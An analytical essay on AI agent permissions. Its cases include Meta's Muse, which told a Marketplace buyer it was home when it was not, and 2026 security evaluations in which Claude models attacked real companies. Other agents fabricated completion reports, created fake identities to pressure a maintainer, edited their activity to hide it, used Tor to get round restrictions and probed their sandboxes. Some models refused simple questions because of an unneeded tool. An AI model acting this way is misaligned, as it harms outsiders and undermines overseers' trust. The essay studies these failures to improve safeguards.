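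The buyer reached the building at about 9:15 pm, when Robb wasn't available. At 9:27 Robb's account automatically replied "Yep I'm here!", and at 9:38 the buyer left and gave Robb a negative rating. *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (Constantin, 2026) reports these times from a screenshot of Muse's message to Robb.

Mint reported an accepted offer of $600, which is almost certainly wrong. NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap* reports that Robb's screenshots show a listing price of CA$15, and Daily Pakistan's *AI Agents 'Out of Control' as Meta AI Muse sells Item* (2026) gives the agreed price as $10. Robb also called the offer a lowball.

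In Meta's first response, David Singleton of the Muse team wrote that when Meta had investigated similar reports, Muse had followed direct instructions and correctly asked for permission. Robb replied that Muse hadn't asked him about the sale until the buyer was already there. Both statements can be true. When Robb reviewed the activity with Meta, he learned that he had chosen "Allow Always" for Marketplace messages, and that this covered a reply template containing the pickup address he had supplied. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) reports that he had expected a separate approval before anyone came to his building. Meta found "no breach of privacy controls" and, according to Robb, intends to make the permission prompt clearer.

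Muse has stronger technical controls than many consumer products. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, a separate program called Sentinel must approve anything Muse sends to the internet, and it determines when to prompt the user. But a check like this gives little protection against messages that a standing permission already covers.

The permission to send messages doesn't account for everything that went wrong, such as the false claim "Yep I'm here!" On another item, Muse apparently suggested that Robb would accept $100 less than the minimum he had set. Meta acknowledged that as an error.

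### Tasks, operations and outcomes

Huang offers a general explanation for cases like Robb's. People authorize a task in ordinary language, such as selling a keyboard, while software permits individual operations, such as sending a Marketplace message. Someone can approve every operation without consenting to the harmful outcome, in this case a stranger waiting outside somebody's home. The outcome depends on what the operations contain and how they combine, and a prompt about one operation may show neither. Huang writes that an approval record might show "forty-seven green lights" but not the outcome they lead to.

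Some of the practitioners had run into the same problem on a smaller scale. One gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, and it changed others too. Another gave an agent full permission, and it added extra files and edited the README. Salerno and colleagues note that both agents may have stayed within their permissions.

Some of Huang's examples fit the argument less well. In one, Replit's coding agent deleted 1,206 executive records from an investor's database, although the investor had written key constraints in capital letters. In another, an Amazon coding tool deleted and recreated a cloud environment, which caused a 13-hour outage. Both look like ordinary failures to check a single drastic operation, which one well-placed approval prompt might have prevented. Robb's case is better evidence because sending a message to a buyer is unremarkable, and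 the trouble came from the messages' combined effect.

Huang draws a strict test from *Intelligent AI Delegation*. If nobody can formally specify the expected outcome, the user has granted a licence instead of defining a task. Most everyday requests would fail this test, including most of what people ask of human assistants. A weaker version, in which the user names the few outcomes that need a fresh decision, seems more useful. Robb did this afterwards, when he told Muse never to agree to a pickup without checking with him. Muse agreed, but unless Meta's software enforces that instruction, it depends on the model's compliance.

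### Shouldn't users read what they approve?

A simple reply is that the user clicked the button. Robb supplied the address and chose "always" over a one-time permission. Anyone who sells things for local pickup could guess that replies to buyers might include an address. People can also pay attention when it matters, as 76.6% of the surveyed practitioners checked requests more carefully when they involved writing, deleting or gaining higher privileges. Whether a click legally binds the user is a separate question, but it seems fair to expect people to read a rare request with serious and obvious consequences.

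The expectation that users will think about each request gets weaker as the number of requests grows. An agent that asks for permission every ten seconds makes 360 requests in an hour, and nobody can consider each one carefully while also doing other work. If the company that designed the prompts knows that users approve nearly all of them, it can't reasonably treat each click as a considered decision.

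Reading a permission also helps only if it includes the information the user needs. Robb could have read "allow always" for Marketplace messages several times without learning that Muse would treat accepting an offer and inviting the buyer over as part of messaging. Claude's users could read "Needs approval" and never see a request to approve the draft. Even a careful refusal may achieve less than the user thinks. After one practitioner turned down several requests from Codex, it stopped asking and continued another way, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals.

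Users can therefore fairly be expected to read permission prompts, but only if designers make them informative. Salerno and colleagues recommend prompts that show whether an action can be undone and give users separate options for refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. They also warn against software that learns from past approvals, since users may click "allow" repeatedly because they are tired, not because they prefer it. A prompt for a standing permission could show examples of what the permission will allow. Robb's could have displayed the reply template with his address in it.

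## Do models know what tools and access they have?

A model can be as wrong about an agent's access as the person who granted it. Here, a model "knows" its runtime if what it writes and does fits the facts. Some of a model's mistakes about its runtime only waste time, but in 2026 several models attacked real organisations during exercises that were supposed to be sealed off from the internet.

### Where a model's information comes from

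Some of what a model knows about tools comes from training. Developers train models on fairly static data, as the survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) notes, so this knowledge stays fixed while the tools change. The deployer can add to it with a system prompt, which is instructions placed before the conversation and may describe the machine and its network. Tool descriptions list what the model can request. The model then learns more from the results of its tool calls.

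The information a model gets about its tools and access can be wrong. A system prompt may describe a network as closed when it is open, and a tool's description may be false. Tool results can also mislead. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) reports that its test database ignored misspelled field names, so an agent that misspelled a field in a filter got the whole database back, with no sign that the filter had failed. The paper excluded 51 runs because of this and similar faults.

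### Inventing tools and denying abilities

Tool hallucination means calling a tool that nobody registered, or calling a real tool with inputs that aren't in the tool's schema. According to *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026), a host can catch both by checking each call against the list of tools it already keeps. This check doesn't help if the model also makes up the tool's answer and passes it to the user.

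*The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models invent a tool or misuse an irrelevant one when they lack the tool they need. For each of 296 tools, the researchers generated a request that only that tool could answer, then withheld the tool. The model had either no tools or one irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. A second model judged whether each response made either error.

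| Model | Error rate with no tools | Error rate with an irrelevant tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.8% | 54.7% |
| Same model, rewarded for using tools without written reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% |
| Same model, rewarded for reasoning and then using tools | 90.2% | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 5.1% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 8.8% | 50.7% |

The training that raised the error rate to 90.2% also made the model better at real tool calls, so a model that is good at using tools may still fail to notice when it has no tools. Training on mathematics problems alone also raised the error rate. But these are small open models, and the difference between the two Qwen generations is larger than the effect of turning reasoning on. We therefore can't infer much from these rates about the strongest current agents.

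Coding agents often make false assumptions about their environment, such as trying to open a file that isn't there. *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo et al., 2026) examined 4,398 recorded runs of the coding agent SWE-agent and found that 43.9% contained at least one call based on a false assumption about the runtime. Failed runs made up four-fifths of the sample, which inflates that figure, but 32.3% of successful runs also contained such a call. About 43% of the bad calls involved files or folders, 42% involved Python packages and names, and most of the rest got a tool's input format wrong. When an agent recovered, it typically needed three more steps. When software pointed out the exact mismatch before the call ran, agents corrected the call at least 95% of the time.

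Models also deny abilities they have. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked six models 500 simple questions, first without tools and then with a related tool that the question didn't require. Correct answers fell from 98.2% to 63.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite could identify an anemometer without tools, but when given a weather tool, it replied that it could only provide weather information. Its score dropped from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool in only 7.8% of trials. Grok 4.1 Fast's score did not fall. The researchers suggest that some models treat a tool's scope as a limit on what they may answer, which would mean they infer a restriction from the tool list that nobody imposed.

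### Reporting actions that never happened

A model may give a false report when a tool fails quietly. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for exact values, such as an account balance, and made every tool call return something unusable. In 14.1% of 688 cases, the model either presented a value that the tool hadn't supplied or gave a false reason for refusing, such as saying it couldn't access balances when it had a tool for doing so. Nearly all of these cases were of the first kind.

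The rate was zero when the tool returned an explicit error. It reached 45.3% when the tool reported success but returned "[REDACTED]" in place of the value. Adding one sentence to the prompt that required the model to state whether retrieval had worked before it answered cut the overall rate to 0.87%. Much of this problem can therefore be fixed without changing the model.

Agents also report actions they never took. In one Gmail cleanup task in *AgentDecept* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its query quota and deleted nothing, then reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happens when nothing is broken. They asked agents running on 12 models to review sets of files that fit well within each model's limits, and counted a file as covered if the agent had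 seen even one line unique to it.

Smyth and colleagues found that the agent left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs it claimed a full review, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. The text the model was working from already included a record of which files it had opened, so missing information doesn't explain the false claims. Smyth and colleagues deliberately make no inference about intent.

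Independent checks seem to reduce false claims of success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found such claims in 44–52% of cases in settings where only the agent could act, but in 3% where an independent process could verify its actions.

### Mistaking a live system for a test

A model can also be wrong about whether it is being tested or is in real use. According to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), models show signs of suspecting a test in real traffic, though much less often than in traditional evaluations. In *SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control robots, the models' visible reasoning suggested that they suspected a test in 19% of hazardous single-turn episodes and 6% of hazardous episodes with continuous control. Most of these episodes came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. It behaved unsafely in 24% of the episodes where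 it suspected a test and in 39% of the others.

A model may be more careful if it suspects its conduct is being tested, but it can be less careful if it concludes that nothing around it is real. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra sometimes attacked a target it had earlier described as probably real. It also claimed the simulation had flaws that the testers checked and found didn't exist.

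### Four exercises with an open connection

In July 2026 Anthropic searched 141,006 runs of its security evaluations and found three incidents in which its Claude models had gained access to outside organisations' systems. It found a fourth in August. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity.

All four incidents took place in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional organisation's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Irregular, a company that tests models' security skills, built the exercises. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), its prompts in the first three incidents described the environment as a simulation, and the models in all four were told that they had no internet access. But a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and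 neither company knew. The prompts also didn't specify which systems the models were allowed to attack. As is usual in these tests, the models ran without the safeguards that block cyberattacks in released products.

| Model | Effect on outsiders | How the session ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Took and altered user records at a real company | In the run studied most closely, it lost access |
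| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a harmful software package that 15 outside systems installed, and reached a security company's database | It ran out of time |
| Internal research model | Gained access to one outside system and downloaded files | It recognised a real company and stopped attacking it |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Changed settings on an outside machine and read one person's personal information | It used up its token budget, having tried eight times to abandon the task |

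OpenAI (2026) reported a very similar case at Irregular. There too, the models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The fictional target happened to share its name with a real domain, and a model attacked the real website, mistaking it for part of the exercise. When OpenAI published its account, Irregular had found no impact beyond that site's data.

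Mythos 5 was also involved in a separate incident that month at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, but the cause was different. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the institute had deliberately given the models internet access.

### What Mythos 5 wrote and what it did

Mythos 5 reached the internet at about action 30 of 1,881. At action 81 it noted that a site's bot protection looked like the real internet. At the next action it wrote that publishing its package on the real registry would be an attack and not okay, then concluded that it was probably in a simulation. Its reasons included the systems' 2026 date, which it took as a sign of staging, and its failure to recognise the authorities that certify secure websites, although they were genuine. When security scanners later installed its package, it described them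 as scripted actors.

Anthropic showed each tool output by itself to separate instances of Mythos 5 to test whether the model could recognise the evidence. Those instances judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the session, the model had clearly described the output that way in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. It attributed the output to the simulation in 72% and didn't address whether the system was real in 27%.

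Anthropic also paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged in about 88% of its answers that they might. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package.

Those answers don't show what caused the actions, so Anthropic used resampling, re-running a model from a point in a recorded session, often after editing what it has seen. If an edit changes the model's behaviour across many re-runs, the edited information probably influenced that behaviour.

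One set of edits added signs that the system was real, such as genuine-looking certificate details. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, it wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of re-runs with these edits, up from about 11% without them. It took actions outside the sandbox about 45% of the time in both cases.

When the researchers added a more explicit line to a tool's output, stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, the model never tried to publish the package by the original route. In 22% of re-runs, however, it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

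A reminder of the task's scope also worked, but the effect faded quickly. The model stopped immediately in 90% of re-runs when the reminder came last in its context. It stopped in 40% when it had taken three turns since the reminder, and never stopped without one. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model's recent activity outweighs an earlier instruction.

### Honest error, bias or recklessness?

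One can reasonably argue that the model made an honest mistake, since Anthropic had told it something false and security exercises often include realistic details. Anthropic initially attributed the incident mainly to the model's false belief, but later revised that explanation.

The gap between 79% and 1% doesn't disprove this. The separate instances hadn't seen the earlier session, and the researchers asked them directly whether each output looked real. The 1% includes only remarks that the model made unprompted. A strong starting assumption can also justify dismissing a clue. Suppose the odds of a simulation are 99 to 1, and a clue is three times as likely on the real internet. After one clue, the odds are still 33 to 1 for a simulation. After ten independent clues, they are about 600 to 1 for reality. Clues from an elaborate replica wouldn't be independent, so the real calculation is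 less clear, but Mythos 5 saw far more than ten clues and never ran a systematic test.

Answers that changed for reasons unrelated to the truth are better evidence of bias. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of ordinary follow-up answers, but in 27% when the researchers described the answer as a private note that operators wouldn't read. When the researchers asked why it was continuing after it had admitted some chance of harm, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back only 7% of the time.

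In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied the UK incident, in which Mythos 5 had targeted the real maintainer of a software project. They identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in models' answers about whether this person was real, and all 15 pointed towards a simulation. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred from a file of instructions for AI coding assistants that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers keep such files. If these were honest mistakes, some would presumably have pointed the other way.

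Bias still doesn't explain why the model carried on after acknowledging that the target might be real. If a mistaken belief had mainly caused the attack, weakening that belief should have made the attack less common. Järviniemi and colleagues found an even wider gap between what the model said and what it did. They edited the summary from which the model resumed its work, inserting as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. When asked separately, Mythos 5 then usually said that an attack would harm real people, but when it resumed the task, it attacked in every sample. After they added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Five of the other six models they tested showed a similar but smaller gap.

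Anthropic calls this recklessness, which describes the behaviour better than "honest error" does. Reality did make some difference to Mythos 5, since the notice stopped the original plan. The notice may have worked where the edited summary failed because it was unambiguous and appeared in the latest output. This is only a guess, because the two experiments used different tasks.

Anthropic looked for signs that the model secretly recognised it was on the real internet, using two interpretability tools that try to read information from a model's internal activity. One measures how closely that activity resembles what usually precedes a particular word. Words of uncertainty such as "perhaps" registered at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, against 8.2% in comparable text. The other tool turns internal activity into a written description. For 44 of the 234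 actions where the model referred to a simulation (19%), the description indicated that something was real.

These results are consistent with the model having unspoken doubts, but they are weak evidence of hidden knowledge. The first difference is small, and the second tool can produce false descriptions. That tool also described 4% of the model's reassuring answers as rationalisations, but it might describe a sincere argument for continuing the same way. Anthropic considers the results inconclusive by themselves and found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest.

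Training may have contributed. Many of the environments in which Anthropic trains its models are simulations, which could teach a model to assume it is in one whenever it is unsure. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that the website or application was fake, and it was right that the website was fake. Anthropic had also removed some exercises that rewarded accepting failure on impossible tasks, and now regards this as a mistake. A version trained with a wider set of such exercises scored 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model (lower is better). But Anthropic found no single root cause.

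Newer models did better in a simulated version of the exercise. Claude Opus 5 took a severely harmful action in 31% of runs and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. The newer models took these harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in this case. But a model that correctly recognises that a system is real may still attack it, as Opus 4.7 did after assuming that the real company was part of the exercise.

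## When do models treat access as permission?

In Irregular's exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the company it attacked was real, but it treated the company's website as part of the exercise, partly because it could reach the site. Its mistake was more about what it was permitted to attack than about what was real. Model developers have published rules that ought to prevent models from inferring permission from access, and these rules can be used to judge what the models did.

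### What the developers' rules require

OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) assigns every instruction a level of authority, and a higher level overrides a lower one:

1. **Root:** fixed rules in the Spec that nobody can override in a conversation.
2. **System:** OpenAI's rules for particular products or groups of users.
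3. **Developer:** instructions from OpenAI's customer, the company that builds an application on the model. This is usually the deployer.
4. **User:** instructions from the person using the application.
5. **Guideline:** weak defaults that the context alone can override.

Text returned by tools, text that a user quotes and the model's own earlier messages rank below all of these and have "No Authority". The model should ignore any instructions in such text unless a higher-level instruction "delegates authority to it". For example, a manager can tell an assistant to follow the steps in a manual, but a claim of authority on a web page doesn't give the page any.

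OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. The AI commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the ranking of OpenAI, developers and users essentially unchanged. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI sets the limits, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within what OpenAI and developers allow.

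In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI asks models to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't address, and to stay faithful to human intent and oversight. A model may consider what a user would want on reflection, but in a passage thezvi quotes, OpenAI warns against treating a prediction of the user's choice as "a decision the user has already made". An agent that follows this rule can't treat its guess that the user would agree as permission.

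Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes some of the new examples. An agent booking a business trip to London proposes limits of $4,000 and 24 hours, and must then stay within them even if exceeding them would serve the user's interests. Another is told to get a $150 airline change fee cancelled by any means, and learns that only bereaved travellers qualify. It may not invent a death in the family, and must admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay. A third may pay a supplier's recurring invoices of under $5,000 without asking, but must stop if the bank details have changed since the previous month. The payment would fit the wording of the permission, but the user gave it to pay a known supplier, and the new account may belong to a fraudster.

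Two of the new rules are directly relevant to the 2026 incidents. According to thezvi, a model may not get around a prohibition by delegating the work or acting indirectly, and it must treat the side effects of its actions as real, even in an apparent test, unless someone explicitly instructs it otherwise. That exception weakens the second rule, because a model could easily take a false statement that it is in a simulation as such an instruction. Testers had told the model this in all four of Anthropic's incidents.

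Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude has a similar order of trust, with Anthropic first, then operators (the companies that build on the model), then users. Under it, Claude should treat instructions inside documents and tool results as information, not as commands. thezvi contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with the Spec's rules of action. Neither document guarantees behaviour, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI acknowledges its current models don't yet fully reflect the Spec.

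A ranking of instructions determines whether an agent should follow its deployer or its user when they disagree. But permission to enter a company's systems has to come from that company, which normally isn't in the ranking, so an agent can obey its user and still have no authority to do what the user asked.

### The company with the matching name

Opus 4.7's task was to find a user's name in a fictional company's chat application, which meant breaking in. According to Anthropic, it attacked the intended target for about 1,800 actions. When that failed, it looked for anything else that belonged to the company and found a real business with a nearly identical name. The model noted that the business's website was real and that it could reach the site from its workstation. It then downloaded the users' email addresses, read private data, deleted an account and collected chat histories.

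Anthropic's researchers paused the record at points during the attack and asked the model about its situation. In 89% of samples it said the company was a real operating business, and in the rest it was unsure. It said it was authorized to access the system in 75% of samples, was unsure in 25%, and never said it was unauthorized. The researchers also asked it to assign probabilities to three explanations. On average it gave 47% to a real company that had an arrangement with the organisers, 27% to a site built for the exercise, and 25% to a real company with no connection to the exercise.

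The model had some reason to think the site was in scope, because the site was reachable from the exercise network and shared the target's name. The prompt stated that there was no internet access, and if that had been true, anything the model could reach would have been inside the exercise. But a real company's live website, with 433 users, was strong evidence that the network was connected to the internet. Once the model had recognised that the site was real, being able to reach it was little evidence that it was in scope.

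In one follow-up exchange, the model put the probability that it was authorized at 95%, reasoning that taking part in a contest with a set target was the authorization. The researchers then asked who specifically had authorized it, whether that authorization covered a real company's production system, and what it should do if it couldn't point to a grant. The model replied that it was not authorized and should have stopped when it reached a real system. It listed things it should not have done, including probably deleting a real user's account, and gave up the search.

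The model conceded the point in 100% of samples. This is weak evidence that it had known all along, because the question was strongly leading and models often go along with leading questions. The concession does show that the model could distinguish permission it had been given from permission it had assumed when somebody raised the matter. It rarely raised the matter itself. When Anthropic replayed key moments of the session, the model questioned ownership or authorization in its reasoning in only 1.5% of re-runs.

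The models in two of the other incidents reasoned similarly. The early version of Opus 4.6 never questioned its authorization in its written reasoning, and when asked, it always answered that it was authorized. The internal research model assumed the machines next to its target on the network were other contestants' targets and treated them as legitimate to attack. Even if it had been right, they would not have been its own targets. In one follow-up answer, the model ruled out attacking other participants' infrastructure.

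### Evidence of reality and evidence of permission

Anthropic also resampled the Opus 4.7 record, adding one piece of information at a time and measuring how often the model still acted on the real site.

| Added to the record | Only read from the site | Wrote to it, scanned it or tried to bypass its login | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.9% | 20.8% | about 69% |
| A domain registration record showing a business several years old | 50% | 16.7% | about 67% |
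| A banner on the company's system stating that access is not permitted | 20.8% | 2.1% | about 23% |
| An operator's note prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These percentages are all multiples of 1/48, which suggests 48 re-runs in each condition. If so, the model acted on the site in 33 of the unmodified runs and 32 of those with the registration record. The record made no meaningful difference because the model already accepted that the company was real. The banner, which gave evidence about permission, reduced the number to 11.

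The banner reached the model inside a tool result. Such text has no authority under a ranking like OpenAI's, but it can still be good evidence. The company's owner is the person entitled to decide who may enter its systems, and the banner indicated what the owner had decided. A model that took the ranking too literally might have disregarded the banner.

A banner inviting everyone to attack the site would deserve much less trust than one forbidding it, even from the same source, because an agent that wrongly believes the invitation may damage a stranger's business. If it wrongly believes a refusal, it loses some work.

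The remaining 23% was probably less serious than it looks. Nearly all of it was reading, and nobody needs permission to read a company's public pages. But the category also includes reading user data, so the figure can't be dismissed entirely.

Refusals from software can have a similar effect. In Claude Code's "auto mode", a classifier reviews each action the agent proposes and can block it, giving the agent a reason. Anthropic tested the classifier on the same record and found it would have blocked 55% of Opus 4.7's actions. In a limited number of re-runs, the model generally stopped attacking the real site after a block, although it continued its reconnaissance. Mythos 5 often tried something similar by another route, as if the block were one more obstacle in the exercise.

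### How a reminder of scope wears off

Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 that only the hosts, services and accounts explicitly named in the task were in scope, and that it was not to interact with any other system. Under a rule like this, a system doesn't have to be specifically prohibited to be off limits.

| Model turns since the reminder | Re-runs in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
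| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The stopping rate fell by 50 percentage points over three turns, 35 of them in the first turn. Anthropic observed the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied closely, so Opus 4.7's perfect result with the operator's note may also have depended on the note being recent.

Under OpenAI's Spec, an instruction stays in force until a later one of equal authority supersedes it or one of higher authority conflicts with it, and a model's own messages have no authority. The Spec doesn't govern Claude, but this is a sensible standard. Mythos 5 often didn't meet it in these re-runs, because its own activity influenced it more than the reminder did.

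This makes a statement of scope at the start of a long session a poor safeguard for deployers. Having the host repeat the statement before every action should help, though these re-runs inserted it only once. A firewall that blocks every unlisted address would work even if the model overlooked the statement.

### Open internet access at the UK AI Security Institute

The internet access in the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) evaluation was deliberate, so the models were right that they were allowed to use it. The difficulty was what they were allowed to use it for.

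According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran a security challenge 122 times in July 2026, using seven models on two simulated networks. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under conditions like those of a capable human attacker. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

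In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and created several fake identities to pressure one of them to approve the change. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. A human maintainer rejected the code.

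An agent also sent files and messages to real people, trying to get them or their AI coding tools to run harmful code. Another left public messages on GitHub, a platform for sharing code, that offered to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge and explained how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used what it had left. Such an invitation gives no more permission than a password left in a file, because the agent that wrote it had no right to grant access on the institute's behalf.

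AISI found no real-world harm from the activity. It detected the activity only because one agent had used Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, to get around restrictions on GitHub.

AISI lists the lack of instructions about internet use and social engineering among the contributing factors. The institute writes that it had not been clear before that models with alignment training needed such instructions. OpenAI reports, however, that the prompt identified the simulated networks the agents could attack and named several systems as off limits. It did not specify how the agents could use the internet along the way.

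Given that omission, an agent might reasonably conclude that it could download a scanning tool from a website the prompt didn't mention. It is much harder to read the omission as permission to deceive a volunteer programmer, who was not part of any network the agents had been told to attack.

It is less clear whether GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its permission. It reused a GitHub token that another company's agent had left in public, tried to get around request limits, and registered accounts with outside services. It also made a server holding attack code reachable from the internet, although the setup didn't work. OpenAI explains that AISI counted these actions as unsanctioned because they involved real services outside the simulated networks and the task didn't require them. A human tester told only "you have internet access" might well have opened an account with an outside service, but would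 have had much less justification for using somebody else's token.

### Unclear scope, a hard task or training?

Unclear scope explains Opus 4.7's behaviour best. None of Anthropic's four prompts specified which systems the models could attack, and a plain prohibition stopped Opus 4.7 completely. This shows that clear limits would have helped, but not that their absence was the whole problem, because a prohibition can also stop behaviour that had other causes. In 112 of the AISI evaluation's 122 runs, agents had the same open connection and took no unsanctioned action. The agents that did go too far had at least been told which networks to target.

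Difficulty with the task also played a part. Opus 4.7 looked elsewhere only after failing for a long time on the intended target. The internal research model did so after its target shut down automatically, and the early Opus 4.6 did so after it accidentally made its own target unreachable. In some of AISI's runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to believe, wrongly, that no solution existed within the intended scope.

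Anthropic tested this explanation by telling the internal research model that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed, as long as it gave a valid reason. The model quit within four turns in every re-run that started when its target went down, but within ten turns in only 40% of those that started later, when it was already debating whether the internet was real. Having no way to quit therefore seems to have caused some of the damage that one might otherwise blame on the lack of a boundary. It can't explain every case, because some of AISI's agents overstepped even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge as intended.

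Training that rewards finishing a task could make a model more likely to look for gaps in its instructions. Anthropic searched its training records for episodes in which a model recognised a constraint and argued its way past it. Among the episodes flagged for Mythos 5, the most common argument (42.1%) was that the tests wouldn't check. Another 12.7% involved finding a loophole, such as deciding that a shortcut was within the letter of the rules. A model reasons in much the same way when it treats a system as permitted because its instructions don't mention that system.

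But the share of flagged episodes fell from 3.4% early in Mythos 5's training to 2.0% late in it. That drop would be surprising if the training had steadily rewarded the habit. Anthropic concluded that its training environments probably don't encourage it directly.

A separate experiment shows that training can have this effect, whether or not it did here. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 to be more willing to "reward hack", meaning to score well by means the designers didn't intend. It then gave the model an exercise with no honest solution and told it that exploiting an unrelated weakness would not count. The model attacked a simulated copy of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, in 38% of runs. None of the eight ordinary Claude models tested did so. The specially trained model overreached despite being told the limit, so a clearer prompt might not have prevented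 the attacks.

The three explanations fit together fairly well. A hard task gives the model a reason to look beyond the intended target, instructions that don't state the scope leave room to argue that this is allowed, and training affects how readily the model accepts that argument. Clearer instructions about scope would probably have been enough for Opus 4.7, but probably not for Mythos 5, which ignored recent reminders in a large share of re-runs.

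### Ordinary coding and office tasks

The model's task in all of these exercises was to break into systems, so it only had to decide whose systems to target. In ordinary work, a model would also have to conclude that bypassing a barrier was acceptable, which one might hope would be rare.

Treating access as permission isn't rare in simulations. Anthropic built scenarios in which the agent could finish its task only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox (the closed environment around it). They covered general software engineering, data engineering and machine learning, and running software systems. Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in 59% of runs, and the rates for the other models ranged from zero to 70%.

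These figures don't estimate how often agents do this in real use, because the tasks were impossible by design and Anthropic doesn't know how often such conditions come up outside the tests. In the scenarios, the agent also faced a barrier, so they measure willingness to bypass a limit better than the tendency to treat open access as permission.

Some of OpenAI's test incidents come closer to that second problem. Tom's Hardware's *Unreleased OpenAI Astra model added terrifying rogue additional instructions to its remit* reports that one model searched a public repository for exposed API keys (passwords that programs use) and made up the figures it needed when it couldn't retrieve them. Another model had to find the names of large lakes online. It worked out the answer with a Python program, then uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite the file as its source. The task was to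 look something up, but the agent published something because it could. These are individual cases and don't show how often this happens.

Researchers could test this directly by giving an agent a routine office task and access to a folder or password that nobody had mentioned. They would vary only the evidence about who owned it and what it was for. The Opus 4.7 re-runs have roughly this design, and a version set in an accounts department would show whether the result holds when nobody has asked the agent to attack anything.

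### Should silence ever count as permission?

Agents sometimes have to act without explicit permission. Someone who asks an agent to fix a bug doesn't list the files it may open, and an agent that asked for approval to open each one would constantly interrupt its user. Models can also err by assuming they have too little permission, as when some stopped answering simple questions after receiving a tool that the questions didn't require.

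But a person's silence can't pass on authority that the person doesn't have. Under the restriction rule, *E* = *U* ∩ *G* ∩ *P*, even a generous reading of the task grant *G* can't add anything missing from the user's own rights *U*. The organisers of Opus 4.7's exercise had no right to break into the real company's website, so neither their failure to exclude it nor an explicit order could have authorized the attack, whatever they meant. The same holds for the open-source project in the AISI case.

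A user's silence is a more useful guide to what is permitted when the user has the authority to grant permission. An agent can reasonably infer permission for steps that are a normal part of the task and easy to undo, such as opening a project file or running a test. The inference is weaker for sending, deleting and paying, and for using a credential that nobody supplied for the job. OpenAI gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. The user was entitled to delete them and hadn't forbidden it, but almost nobody would interpret the request as asking for that.

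This can be hard to apply inside a company, where people share folders and service accounts and ownership isn't obvious. An agent that isn't sure should ask, but each question takes somebody's attention. An agent encounters a new system or credential far less often than it makes a tool call, though, so a host could require it to identify who granted access the first time it uses each one. Being asked who granted access made Opus 4.7 change its answer every time.

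When asked where its authorization came from, Opus 4.7 first cited its participation in the contest. A host that accepted any plausible reply would have let it continue, so the host would need to check the answer against a record kept outside the model.

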